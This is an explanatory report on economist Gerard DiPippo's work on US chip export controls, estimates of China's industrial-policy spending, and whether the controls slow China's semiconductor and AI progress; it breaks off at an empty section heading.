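# Gerard DiPippo on US chip export controls and China's technological capacity

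## DiPippo's career and what the chip controls restrict

Gerard DiPippo is an economist who studies China's growth, industrial policy (government support for chosen firms, industries or activities) and economic relations with the United States. He spent 11 years in US intelligence, then worked at two think tanks and a financial-information company. By June 2026 he had left the second think tank, RAND, for the consultancy Eurasia Group.

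DiPippo's work addresses three questions: how much China spends on industrial policy and what it gets for the money, whether US restrictions on computer chips hold back China's semiconductor and AI industries, and whether the prospect of lost trade and sanctions could deter Beijing from a war over Taiwan. The questions are related. Beijing spends partly to achieve self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut them off. The US has already cut off chips, and in a crisis over Taiwan, Washington and its allies might try to cut off much more.

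### From the CIA to Eurasia Group

DiPippo holds a bachelor's degree in economics and philosophy from Dartmouth College. He was a senior economic analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, covering East Asia, South Asia and global economic issues. According to ChinaFile, from 2018 to 2021 he was deputy national intelligence officer for economic issues at the National Intelligence Council, which combines intelligence agencies' judgements for policymakers, and led the agencies' economic analysis of East Asia. Such analysis normally stays secret, so the public record of his work effectively begins with his next job.

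DiPippo next joined a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he was a senior fellow in the Economics Program. Most of his publicly available work comes from his time at CSIS and RAND. With colleagues at CSIS, he wrote *Red Ink* (2022), an estimate of China's spending on industrial policy. He also gave long interviews about the sanctions against Russia, in the Mercatus Center's *Gerard DiPippo on the Russia Sanctions, Demographic Decline*, and about the technology contest with China, in *Gerard DiPippo on CIA, US-China Tech War, and Taiwan Risks* (2022), a podcast released six weeks after the chip rules described below.

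DiPippo then worked at Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial-information company Bloomberg, where a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists him as senior geoeconomics analyst. He held the job at some point between February 2023, when ChinaFile still listed him at CSIS, and February 2025, when the RAND newsletter *China's Economy* (2025) presented him as a member of its staff. In that newsletter, which is fairly representative of his commentary, he held that the story of China's economic decline and the story of its growing economic and technological power are both true.

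RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, had set up its China Research Center only in December 2024. RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024) describes the center's field as China's internal politics, its domestic problems and the non-military side of its competition with other states. DiPippo became an associate director there and worked on long public papers. RAND's *Gerard DiPippo* lists three: *Is China's Economic Plan Changing?* (2025), *Full Stack* (2025), on Chinese industrial policy for AI, and the longest, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026). A gift from the philanthropist Michael Tang helped pay for the 2026 study; RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. When the study was published on June 11, 2026, its author note already used the past tense, stating that DiPippo "was"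 an associate director.

Eurasia Group describes DiPippo's current job as helping clients understand how economic and geopolitical forces intersect. Bloomberg Economics also writes largely for paying customers. Part of DiPippo's work is therefore not public, and the Bloomberg years overlap with Washington's later revisions of the chip rules, which makes it harder to trace how DiPippo's opinion of the rules developed. Much of the public work is co-written, and a joint paper includes only what its contributors agreed to say, which may leave out some of what each of them thinks.

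### Who controls the steps in making a chip

In October 2025, DiPippo (2025) wrote on social media that Beijing had been copying the American economic-security toolkit, including the effort to preserve chokepoints. A chokepoint is a hard-to-replace product or step in a supply chain that few suppliers control. The chip industry has several, and the United States controlled most of them in 2022.

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, using specialised software for electronic design automation. Three firms led the market for this software in 2022: Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. All three had their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, though Mentor belonged to the German company Siemens, as Greg Allen explained in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. American firms also led in designing AI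 chips. Allen cited a Fubon Securities estimate that Nvidia alone made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia's lead came partly from its chips' speed, but also from CUDA, its platform for programming AI software. A customer who gives up Nvidia's chips has to rebuild everything that CUDA supplies free.

The controls also restrict chipmaking machines. A chip factory needs equipment to print patterns on discs of silicon, etch them, deposit thin films of material and inspect the result, and US, Dutch and Japanese firms supply most of it. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced printing (lithography) machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. American suppliers dominate many other categories, and according to Allen, no advanced factory anywhere can do without them. Suppliers' engineers also work inside the factories, fixing faults and replacing parts, so withdrawing them can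 slow down a plant that already owns its machines.

Nvidia and its American rival AMD own no factories and send their designs to other companies to be made. The leading manufacturers are TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, with the American firm Intel also near the front. The industry ranks them by process node, the name of a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 14 or 7 nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced chip, one that fits more transistors into the same area and does more computing for the same electricity. Intel began mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (which calculate, while memory chips store data), got there in 2022, eight years later by Allen's reckoning. The gap may have been smaller. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, also from late 2022, mentioned a claim, unverified at the time, that SMIC was already producing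 7-nanometre devices without the extreme ultraviolet machines that most people in the industry thought necessary. But the claim was only that SMIC was producing some chips at that node, which is much easier than producing them cheaply in volume.

The last step is to install the finished chips in data centres. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working on a single calculation, so both the speed of each chip and the speed at which chips exchange results matter. The computing power available for training and running AI models is called compute. Chinese technology companies owned and ran their own data centres, but mostly used American chips in them.

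DiPippo signed neither of these CSIS papers, although he worked there when his colleagues wrote them.

### The rules of October 7, 2022

An export control is a rule that bans sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The US first restricted AI chips as a class in late August 2022, when letters from the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best ones to China. After the restrictions became public on September 1, critics argued that they would help Chinese chip designers by removing Nvidia as a competitor. Those designers had been unable to win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and unable to improve because they had no customers. Allen thought this was a sound objection only to a policy that stopped there. The October rules also restricted earlier stages of the supply chain, so that Chinese designers who gained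 customers would still lack the software, factories and machines to serve them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, phased in the rules between October 7 and October 21. The rules mostly require licences, but the bureau reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial". Allen called the result a ban in practice, though not in law.

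The controls are most exact for AI chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needs a licence for China if it meets two conditions. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, must be at least 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers is exactly at the second threshold (600 × 8 = 4,800), and so is one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest product counts. For example, a chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (a product of 4,000) and 310 trillion at 16 bits (4,960) exceeds the threshold.

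The data-exchange test is meant to separate chips for data centres from chips for single machines, such as games consoles, so a chip with slow enough connections stays below this limit however fast it calculates. Some of these chips still need a licence under a further provision, which covers a wider range of chips and computers if the exporter knows that they will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of computing capacity at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

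For chipmaking equipment the rules work in two ways. Some advanced machines need a licence to go anywhere in China. Beyond those, anything at all that falls under US export regulations needs one if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory above a certain level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the levels:

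- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it;
- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the features sit) or less;
- NAND, the flash memory that stores data long-term, with 128 layers or more.

An old, ordinary machine could thus still go to a factory that makes simple chips, but not to SMIC's 14-nanometre line. Allen took this to mean that Washington, which had previously been content to stay two generations ahead, now wanted to shut that line down. Washington treated foreign multinationals' factories in China more leniently, deciding case by case, and TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year licences for their Chinese operations. The rules also restrict parts for Chinese firms trying to build their own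 chipmaking equipment.

The controls would achieve little if a Chinese company could order its chips from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by applying US law to goods made outside the United States if they are the direct product of certain American software or technology, or if they come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a Taiwanese manufacturer needs a US licence to make a Chinese-designed AI chip above the threshold and ship it to China, even if no American company is involved in the sale.

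In 2020 Washington had already applied a version of the rule to one company, the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. Its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, lost its foreign manufacturers and, by Allen's account, dropped out of the market for several years. The October rules put 28 Chinese organisations under similar restrictions, including the national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. The rules also cover every Chinese designer of AI and supercomputing chips above the thresholds.

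The last restriction applies to "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies. They need a licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, and support includes shipping, arranging shipment of or servicing equipment that is not otherwise subject to US export law. An American engineer therefore needs a licence even to service a Dutch machine used to make those chips. *A Seismic Shift* reported that at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms were US citizens and might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. It also reported that ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while the company studied the rules.

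### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and humanitarian reasons for the rules. It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rules were meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for these uses.

Yet the limits apply to a Chinese hospital or online shop as much as to a weapons laboratory. The bureau justified this by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of tying civilian industry to the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using a chip. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology, whose supercomputers the US government linked to work on nuclear weapons. According to Allen, the university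 kept building supercomputers with the banned processors, which it bought through shell companies. If narrow controls can be evaded this way, the case for controlling sales to the whole country is strong, though doing so also restricts a good deal of harmless business.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a larger aim than the bureau's. He said the United States used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. A policy could achieve either aim and fail at the other, because keeping chips out of weapons laboratories depends on who gets them, while the size of the lead depends on how far China advances as a whole. Anyone who wants to credit the controls with widening the lead has to estimate how far China would have advanced without them.

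The controls also depended on other governments. At the end of 2022 neither the Netherlands nor Japan had adopted matching controls, so their firms could still sell China many machines that American firms could not. When US officials announced the rules, they acknowledged to reporters that their own controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

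## How much China spends on industrial policy, and what it gets

How far China would have advanced without the chip controls depends partly on how much Beijing was already spending to advance. Beijing publishes no total, and its disclosures to the World Trade Organization list types of subsidy but no amounts. In *Red Ink*, a study funded by the US State Department, DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) therefore used other data to estimate spending by China and seven other economies. They counted only support for chosen firms or sectors, not roads, schools, farm subsidies or general help for small businesses. They did not assess whether the spending does any good.

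### Nine categories of support

The estimate for China in 2019 has nine parts. The last three have no counterpart in the figures for other economies.

| Category | Main data source | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies | Company filings | 0.38% |
| Tax breaks unrelated to research | Company filings | 0.38% |
| Tax breaks for research and development (R&D) | OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0.07% |
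| Government funding of business R&D | OECD | 0.07% |
| Below-market credit | Interest rates paid by state-owned and private firms | 0.52% |
| State investment funds | Zero2IPO, a research firm | 0.07% |
| Below-market land (China only) | WIND, a Chinese data provider | 0.21% |
| State-owned firms' unpaid bills (China only) | Industrial survey, Ministry of Finance | 0.04% |
| Swaps of debt for shares (China only) | State Council | under 0.01% |

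Companies listed on a stock exchange disclose the subsidies they receive. For state-owned firms, DiPippo and colleagues calculated the ratio of subsidies to sales at listed firms and applied it to the sales of all state-owned firms, which gave 304 billion yuan. Beijing does not publish the private sector's total revenue, so for private firms they counted only the subsidies that listed ones reported. The estimate therefore leaves out any direct subsidies to unlisted private firms. They estimated tax refunds in the same way, then subtracted research support that the OECD figures already covered.

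Below-market credit, meaning loans at lower interest than the borrower would pay without state support, is the largest item and the hardest to estimate. No public record shows which Chinese bank loans serve industrial policy, so the authors compared the borrowing costs of state-owned and private firms. Following the analyst Thomas Gatley, they estimated that state-owned firms pay 1.4 percentage points less on bonds and 0.5 points less on bank loans, and multiplied each gap by the amount of that debt state-owned firms owed. A state-owned firm with 100 billion yuan of bank loans thus counts as receiving 500 million yuan a year. For most of the other economies, they took the loans of development banks and export credit agencies and valued the help at the difference in yield between safe and risky corporate bonds.

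Counting state-owned firms' cheap credit as industrial policy is the most debatable step in the estimate. These firms borrow cheaply mainly because lenders expect the government to back them, and a state-owned hotel benefits from that as much as a state-owned chipmaker. DiPippo and his coauthors concede that this credit is not industrial policy under a narrow definition, but defend using it as the best proxy available.

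When a state fund buys shares, it receives an asset in return, so only the amount it overpays is a subsidy. These funds rarely disclose what they pay per share, so DiPippo and his coauthors assumed an overpayment of 10 percent in every economy they studied.

The China-only items needed assumptions too. Local governments sell firms the right to use land, and the study compares the price of negotiated sales with the market price. The data stop in 2017, so the 2019 figure is an average of earlier years. State-owned firms also make private suppliers wait for payment, which amounted to an interest-free loan of more than 7 trillion yuan in 2019. Borrowing that much from banks at the average rate would have cost 430 billion yuan. The study counts only 38 billion because it applies the half-point interest rate gap from its credit estimate. The larger number seems closer to what the state-owned firms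 saved, and using it would raise the total by about 0.4 percent of GDP.

The authors left out tariffs, rules that force foreign firms to produce locally, credit guarantees, and political signals about which industries are safe to invest in. They also left out government procurement, which they suspected was the biggest omission.

### The 2019 results

| Economy | Share of GDP | Billion dollars, purchasing power parity | Largest category |
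|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.73% | 406.5 | Below-market credit |
| South Korea | 0.67% | 14.8 | Government funding of business R&D |
| France | 0.55% | 18.2 | R&D tax breaks |
| Japan | 0.50% | 27.1 | Below-market credit |
| Germany | 0.41% | 19.3 | Below-market credit |
| Taiwan | 0.41% | 5.0 | R&D tax breaks |
| United States | 0.39% | 84.0 | Government funding of business R&D |
| Brazil | 0.33% | 10.7 | Tax breaks unrelated to research |

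Without the three China-only items, China's total is 1.48 percent of GDP, still more than twice South Korea's. Dropping below-market credit for every economy as well leaves China with about 0.96 percent and South Korea with 0.55. The doubtful treatment of credit therefore affects the size of China's lead but not its first place. DiPippo and colleagues also think they probably counted some research support twice for France, Germany and others, which would make China's lead look smaller than it is.

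The Chinese total was 1.71 trillion yuan, or $248 billion at the market exchange rate of about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. It was $407 billion at purchasing power parity, the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. That rate is only about 4.2 yuan to the dollar because prices are lower in China.

The market exchange rate is the right one for money spent abroad, since low rents and wages in China don't reduce the price of, for instance, a Dutch lithography machine. It also suits comparisons with other sums converted at that rate, such as the authors' $240 billion figure for China's defence spending. Purchasing power parity is better for judging how much the money buys inside China, for example in engineers' time or factory construction. The choice matters most in comparisons with the United States. China spent about three times as much as the US at market rates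 and nearly five times as much at purchasing power parity. Neither conversion is needed to measure the burden on China's own economy, since the share of GDP is the same in any currency.

### Why other estimates are higher

Four months after *Red Ink* came out, co-author Scott Kennedy more than doubled its estimate of China's industrial policy spending, to 4.9 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion a year (Chen 2022, *Big Spender*). The revised estimate is Kennedy's, not DiPippo's. Most of the increase came from higher values for financial tools, such as guidance funds and cheap credit for state-owned firms. Kennedy also added government procurement, which had mattered greatly for electric cars. Government departments accounted for more than 40 percent of China's electric car sales between 2009 and 2017.

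How much procurement adds to China's industrial policy spending depends largely on how a subsidy is defined. If a city buys a bus, only the amount it pays above the market price would be a subsidy under the rule in *Red Ink*. Official procurement in China was 2.5 percent of GDP in 2024. If the state overpaid by 10 percent on all of it, the subsidy would be a little over 0.2 percent of GDP. Counting the full value of the purchases would add more than the entire *Red Ink* total.

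The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate is a more serious challenge, because it covers fewer instruments and is still much higher. In 2025 the economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao estimated that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land were worth roughly 4 percent of GDP in 2023. In their 2026 RAND study, DiPippo and his colleagues attribute most of the gap to the IMF economists' decisions to value credit and land at market prices and to assume that unlisted firms get support at the same rate as listed ones. DiPippo and his colleagues also wrongly describe *Red Ink* as leaving out implicit support, when it counted both cheap credit and cheap land but priced them differently.

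The estimated size of the land subsidy depends heavily on the price used for comparison. The IMF economists compared plots sold to manufacturers with plots within a kilometre sold to other buyers at about the same time, and found that manufacturers paid roughly two-thirds less. Counting the whole difference as a subsidy assumes that the other kind of buyer would have paid the higher price for the manufacturer's plot.

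A study that DiPippo and colleagues cite provides a rough check on the assumption about unlisted firms. It found that listed firms received 30 to 50 percent of all subsidies to industrial firms from 2007 to 2013, so total subsidies were about 2 to 3.3 times what listed firms received. Applying listed firms' subsidy rate to all manufacturers multiplies their subsidies by four, because they earned about 25 percent of manufacturing revenue in 2023. If the earlier pattern still holds, extrapolating by revenue overstates cash subsidies by 20 to 100 percent. The *Red Ink* method understates them, since unlisted private firms certainly receive some subsidies.

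Better data on what unlisted firms receive and what guidance funds pay for shares, among other things, would settle part of this dispute, but no data can settle whether a state-owned firm's cheap loan is industrial policy or just a privilege of state ownership. The estimates also cover different years. The 1.73 percent is best read as a lower bound, as its authors intended, and the true figure for the instruments that both studies cover probably lies between it and the IMF's 4 percent. Researchers at the consultancy Rhodium Group also studied China's state support and, as the title of their 2025 report *Far from Normal* indicates, judged it to be well outside the norm.

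Beijing's reply is more about the effects of industrial policy than the amount spent. In consultations with the IMF, Chinese officials attributed the country's export strength mainly to economies of scale, integrated supply chains and a large, educated workforce. They gave industrial policy a "secondary role", which could be true even if China spends more than any other country. DiPippo and colleagues answer that the officials separate factors that work together, because industrial policy itself lowers costs and expands capacity.

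### From subsidies to mandates

In the RAND study, DiPippo and colleagues use the term techno-industrial policy for China's merging of industrial policy with science and technology policy, and sort it into 18 instruments in five channels:

- **Fiscal:** direct subsidies, tax breaks, research support, government procurement and programmes to recruit talent.
- **Financial:** state shareholdings, directed credit and stock and bond markets.
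- **Real economy:** cheap land and energy, industrial parks, and rules on trade and foreign investment.
- **Party and firms:** the privileges of state-owned firms, Communist Party influence inside companies, and schemes that promote selected private firms.
- **Overseas:** the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of building and investing abroad), foreign lending, industrial parks in other countries and technical standards.

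Several measurable instruments of industrial policy have shrunk. Subsidies reported by 5,377 listed non-financial firms rose from about 80 billion yuan in 2013 to 240 billion in 2022, then fell to 182 billion in 2025. As a share of the firms' revenue, they peaked at 0.46 percent in 2020 and fell to 0.29 percent by 2025. DiPippo and colleagues measured tax breaks by multiplying each firm's profit by the gap between the standard 25 percent profit tax and the rate the firm actually paid. By this measure, tax breaks fell from 367 billion yuan in 2022 to 308 billion in 2025.

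The main reason is tight government budgets. Government revenue has stagnated since 2020, and the combined budget deficit reached 9 percent of GDP in 2025. Local governments, which used to provide much of the support, lost income from land sales when the property market slumped.

These figures may overstate the fall in support. Tax breaks shrink when profits fall, even if the rules stay as generous. Since 2024, Beijing has also paid households to replace old cars, appliances and electronics. Central funding for this rose from about 150 billion yuan in 2024 to 300 billion in 2025, with a cut to 250 billion planned for 2026. The money goes to buyers, so it probably does not appear in manufacturers' accounts, though manufacturers get much of the benefit. The 2025 increase alone was larger than the drop in listed firms' subsidies since 2022, although unlisted firms may have lost substantial subsidies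 too.

Meanwhile, Beijing has relied more on orders to buy Chinese goods. Government agencies must buy domestic operating systems, databases and servers that meet Chinese security standards. State-owned firms face pressure to try out newly developed Chinese machinery, and the central government pays most of the premium for insurance against its failure. Rules issued in September 2025 give domestic goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. If officials apply this by cutting the domestic price by a fifth when comparing bids, a Chinese product at 120 yuan counts as 96 and beats a foreign one at 100. The agency then pays an extra 20 yuan, which no budget records as a subsidy.

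This makes future estimates harder, because a count like the one in *Red Ink* would show support falling even while buyers and firms kept paying for the policy. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether the change makes policy more efficient or only adds unfunded obligations.

### The trouble with guidance funds

Government guidance funds buy stakes in firms in priority sectors. The state provides the initial money and sets the priorities, and professional managers pick the companies, often with private co-investors. China had fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. By 2025 the funds had commitments of more than 13 trillion yuan but had invested only about half of that.

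In principle, government investment funds suit new technology better than subsidies do, because an investor can wait for results and accept some failures, but many funds did neither. DiPippo and colleagues report that funds typically ran for six or seven years, while many firms developing difficult technology need 12 to 15. More than half of local funds signed contracts obliging a start-up to buy back the fund's shares if it missed targets for revenue or a stock-market listing, so the investment works like a loan that the company must repay when it is already in trouble.

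Local funds also had to invest in their own area, so a poor province with no promising technology firms might back weak ones, and cities duplicated one another's chip plants and electric-car projects. Many funds depended on land revenue, which collapsed, and by 2023 fewer than a third had met their fundraising targets. Still, research cited in the RAND study found that the funds eased firms' access to capital and increased patenting. The first phase of the national chip fund reported a 125 percent return for 2014 to 2019, though its managers came under investigation for corruption in 2022.

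In new guidelines issued in January 2025, Beijing told officials not to judge a fund on one project or one year. A year later it added lists of permitted and forbidden investments, along with annual evaluations that can lead to warning letters and lower management fees. These evaluations work against the earlier guidelines by giving managers a reason to avoid the long, risky investments that the guidelines were meant to protect. DiPippo and colleagues doubt that closer supervision alone will be enough, because short horizons and local restrictions are part of the funds' design.

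### How much of China's rise policy explains

The RAND authors judge that industrial policy has been "a meaningful contributor, albeit unevenly", and that its role is clearest in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, telecoms equipment and drones. In these industries costs fall as producers make more, so a firm that can sell at a loss for some years may end up with lower costs than its rivals. State support made those losses easier to finance and drew suppliers into the same industry. Policy has been less reliable at moving money from weak firms to strong ones.

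The evidence on subsidies supports the second half of this judgement better than the first. In a 2022 study of Chinese firms, Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren found that more productive firms were less likely to receive subsidies, and that recipients' productivity often stagnated or fell even as they hired more people. The IMF economists estimated that misallocation from industrial policy had lowered productivity by about 1.2 percent and GDP by up to 2 percent. According to a 2026 OECD analysis, subsidies explain around 60 percent of the global market share gained by expanding Chinese firms, compared with 22 percent for expanding firms in general, but have not brought significant gains in productivity or profitability.

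No study has isolated the effect of China's industrial policy on its technology. Beijing often backs industries that are already growing, so their later success may owe little to its support. DiPippo and his colleagues acknowledge this and say a full assessment is beyond the scope of their study.

They also suggest that competition between cities may have produced both the waste and the success. When dozens of cities each supported a car or solar company, many of the factories were redundant, but the resulting price wars drove costs down to a level that foreign firms struggled to match. Beijing is now trying to stop these price wars, which may remove some of the benefit along with the waste. The idea is plausible for solar panels and batteries, but it is hard to test because almost any failed project can be excused afterwards as an unavoidable result of competition.

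### Slow growth and technological strength

DiPippo argues in *Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old* (2025) that China's slow growth and its rising technological strength are both real. The two are compatible because GDP adds up everything an economy produces, so a slump in a sector as large as property can hold down the total while battery and car makers expand. The later RAND figures fit this argument. Consumer demand is weak and government revenue is flat, yet China's share of the world's research spending rose from 4 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2023, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranks China first in research output for 66 of the 74 technologies it tracks.

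A critic can accept both facts and still doubt that they can last together. Property paid for much of the new economy through land sales, which financed guidance funds and local subsidies, and the property slump hurt both. Factories also need customers, but Chinese households are spending a growing share of their money on services, and foreign governments may refuse to accept ever more Chinese goods. On this view, the technological gains are partly a product of the boom years, and slow growth will erode them.

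So far the shortage of money has hit cash subsidies and procurement harder than research. China's total R&D spending rose from under 2 percent of GDP in 2013 to 2.8 percent by 2025, and the government's science budget has held fairly steady at about 0.9 percent. The central government can also still borrow heavily, even if many local governments cannot. The objection is therefore more convincing for mass manufacturing, which depends on finding buyers, than for research, which Beijing can keep funding for years.

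## Whether chip controls hold back China's semiconductors and AI

Beijing can keep funding research, but it cannot buy lithography machines that ASML is barred from selling. DiPippo has published little under his own name on how much such gaps slow China down. RAND's *Gerard DiPippo — Publications* lists three works, none of them devoted to chip controls. Matthew Reynolds, DiPippo's colleague in the Economics Program, explained the October 2022 rules in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*. The record is thinnest for DiPippo's time at Bloomberg Economics.

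DiPippo's solo statements are about Chinese technology in general. He wrote that Beijing and local governments would keep backing high-tech industries and rising firms such as the AI company DeepSeek, however weak growth was, and that Western policymakers "shouldn't be surprised when China continues to catch up". CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes the passage with approval. He made a similar argument in a talk on April 30, 2025, summarised in NSI's *Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old* (2025). Neither statement establishes what effect the controls have, since China might catch up despite them, because of loopholes in them, or even because of the controls themselves. DiPippo's most direct position on the controls is in *Full Stack* (June 2025), where he is the fourth of five authors.

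### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

The controls had their most public test on August 29, 2023, when Huawei released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. The launch was quiet but made major news a week later, according to Hogan (2023) in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress*. By then the analysis firm TechInsights had taken the phone apart with Bloomberg News. They found that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, at 7 nanometres, as CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* recounts. The October 2022 rules were supposed to keep SMIC from making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below.

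SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines. Washington had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to keep them from the company, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. SMIC used the previous generation of machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light. A single exposure with that light cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart, and a 7-nanometre chip needs some lines about half that distance apart. (Node names such as "7-nanometre" stopped matching any measurement on the chip long ago.) Engineers get round this limit with multiple patterning. They split a dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and print one in the gaps of another, or they coat the sides of printed lines with a thin film and use the film to double the number of lines. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without extreme ultraviolet light.

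Machines other than lithography tools were less of an obstacle. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, pointed out that a tool that deposits metal for older chips can mostly do the same for advanced ones, because lithography determines how closely the features sit. If Washington allows sales to factories that make older chips but bans sales to those that make advanced ones, the restriction therefore depends on how buyers use the machines after delivery.

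Multiple patterning makes volume production expensive. Each extra exposure takes up time on an expensive machine and must align with the last to within a few nanometres, so output falls and defects increase. Defects ruin a larger share of large chips. In the simplest model, they land on the silicon at random, and the share of chips without a fatal defect is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With a hypothetical D of 0.2, about 82 percent of one-square-centimetre chips, roughly the size of a phone processor, would work, but only 30 percent of six-square-centimetre chips, the size of a large AI chip, would. A process that is economical for expensive phones can therefore be far too costly for data centres.

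Assessments of SMIC's process differed. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared the same small processor core in Huawei's chip and in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made at a nominally newer node. It found about equal speed and power use, which it attributed partly to SMIC's good yield (the share of chips that work) and Samsung's poor one. Hawkins and Diaz (2024) reported in *Huawei’s 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is ‘years behind what we have’* that Raimondo took Huawei's latest phone as proof that China still lagged in cutting-edge chips. Both judgements can be right, because SMIC could match Samsung's 2022 process and still trail TSMC's best. The phone shows that the rules failed to hold SMIC at 14 nanometres, but it is much weaker evidence about China's ability to fill data centres with AI chips.

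### *Full Stack*, layer by layer

In *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) study China's support for every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications. They expect this support to speed up China's progress, although they credit private firms with most of the growth so far. They also judge that US-led controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment limit the compute available to Chinese developers, and that this bottleneck is hard to overcome "even with massive state support".

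The shortage begins with chips. Chan (2025), in *China's AI industrial policy*, a summary by the lead author, writes that China is building its own alternative to every layer of AI technology, largely because of escalating US sanctions. Much of the money comes from state funds. According to Maginative's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy*, a national AI fund set up in January 2025 draws on the third round of the national chip fund. That round has registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), which Maginative misprints as 47.5 billion yuan. Chan and colleagues find waste in chips too, because those China does have are poorly distributed among companies. The scarcity also means developers must choose between training their next model on the Nvidia hardware their engineers know and spending time adapting their software to Chinese chips that no foreign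 government can cut off.

Beijing is building a national network to pool computing power and run more of it on renewable energy from the western provinces, but Chan reports that many data centres were badly built and that the country remained far behind the US in compute. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) reports that local governments also give out compute vouchers. These lower start-ups' bills for computing time but do not increase the number of chips in the country.

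AI model development depends more on private companies. State-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab do basic research, write industry standards and train researchers. Chinese firms publish many of their models for anyone to download, which Chan describes as a strategy for winning users from American platforms.

In its summary of the paper, RAND says state support could help with talent, electricity for data centres and a chip supply chain that can withstand sanctions. Of these three areas, the supply chain is where foreign governments can most directly obstruct Beijing.

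Chinese policymakers care most about **applications** of AI, according to Chan. They want AI to raise productivity in factories, hospitals and government offices, and they give particular priority to robotics and industrial automation. They are not focused on being first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, though some Chinese companies are, including DeepSeek.

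Chan and colleagues conclude that China will probably remain "at least a close second" to the United States. How much that should reassure Washington depends on which AI capability is being compared. A country short of chips can still do very well at putting AI into factories, where small, cheap models are often enough, but do much worse at training the largest systems.

In the 2026 RAND study, DiPippo and colleagues treat chips mainly as an area where China is not yet self-reliant. They show that China is a net importer of integrated circuits, and note that its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" on core technologies, including chips. The import balance is a crude measure of the controls' effect, since most of the chips China buys abroad are ordinary ones that the controls don't cover, and China re-exports many of them in phones and computers. The five-year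 plan is better evidence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, reads it as an effort to get more output from hardware China already has, which a government with plenty of chips would have less reason to do.

### How the rules changed after 2022

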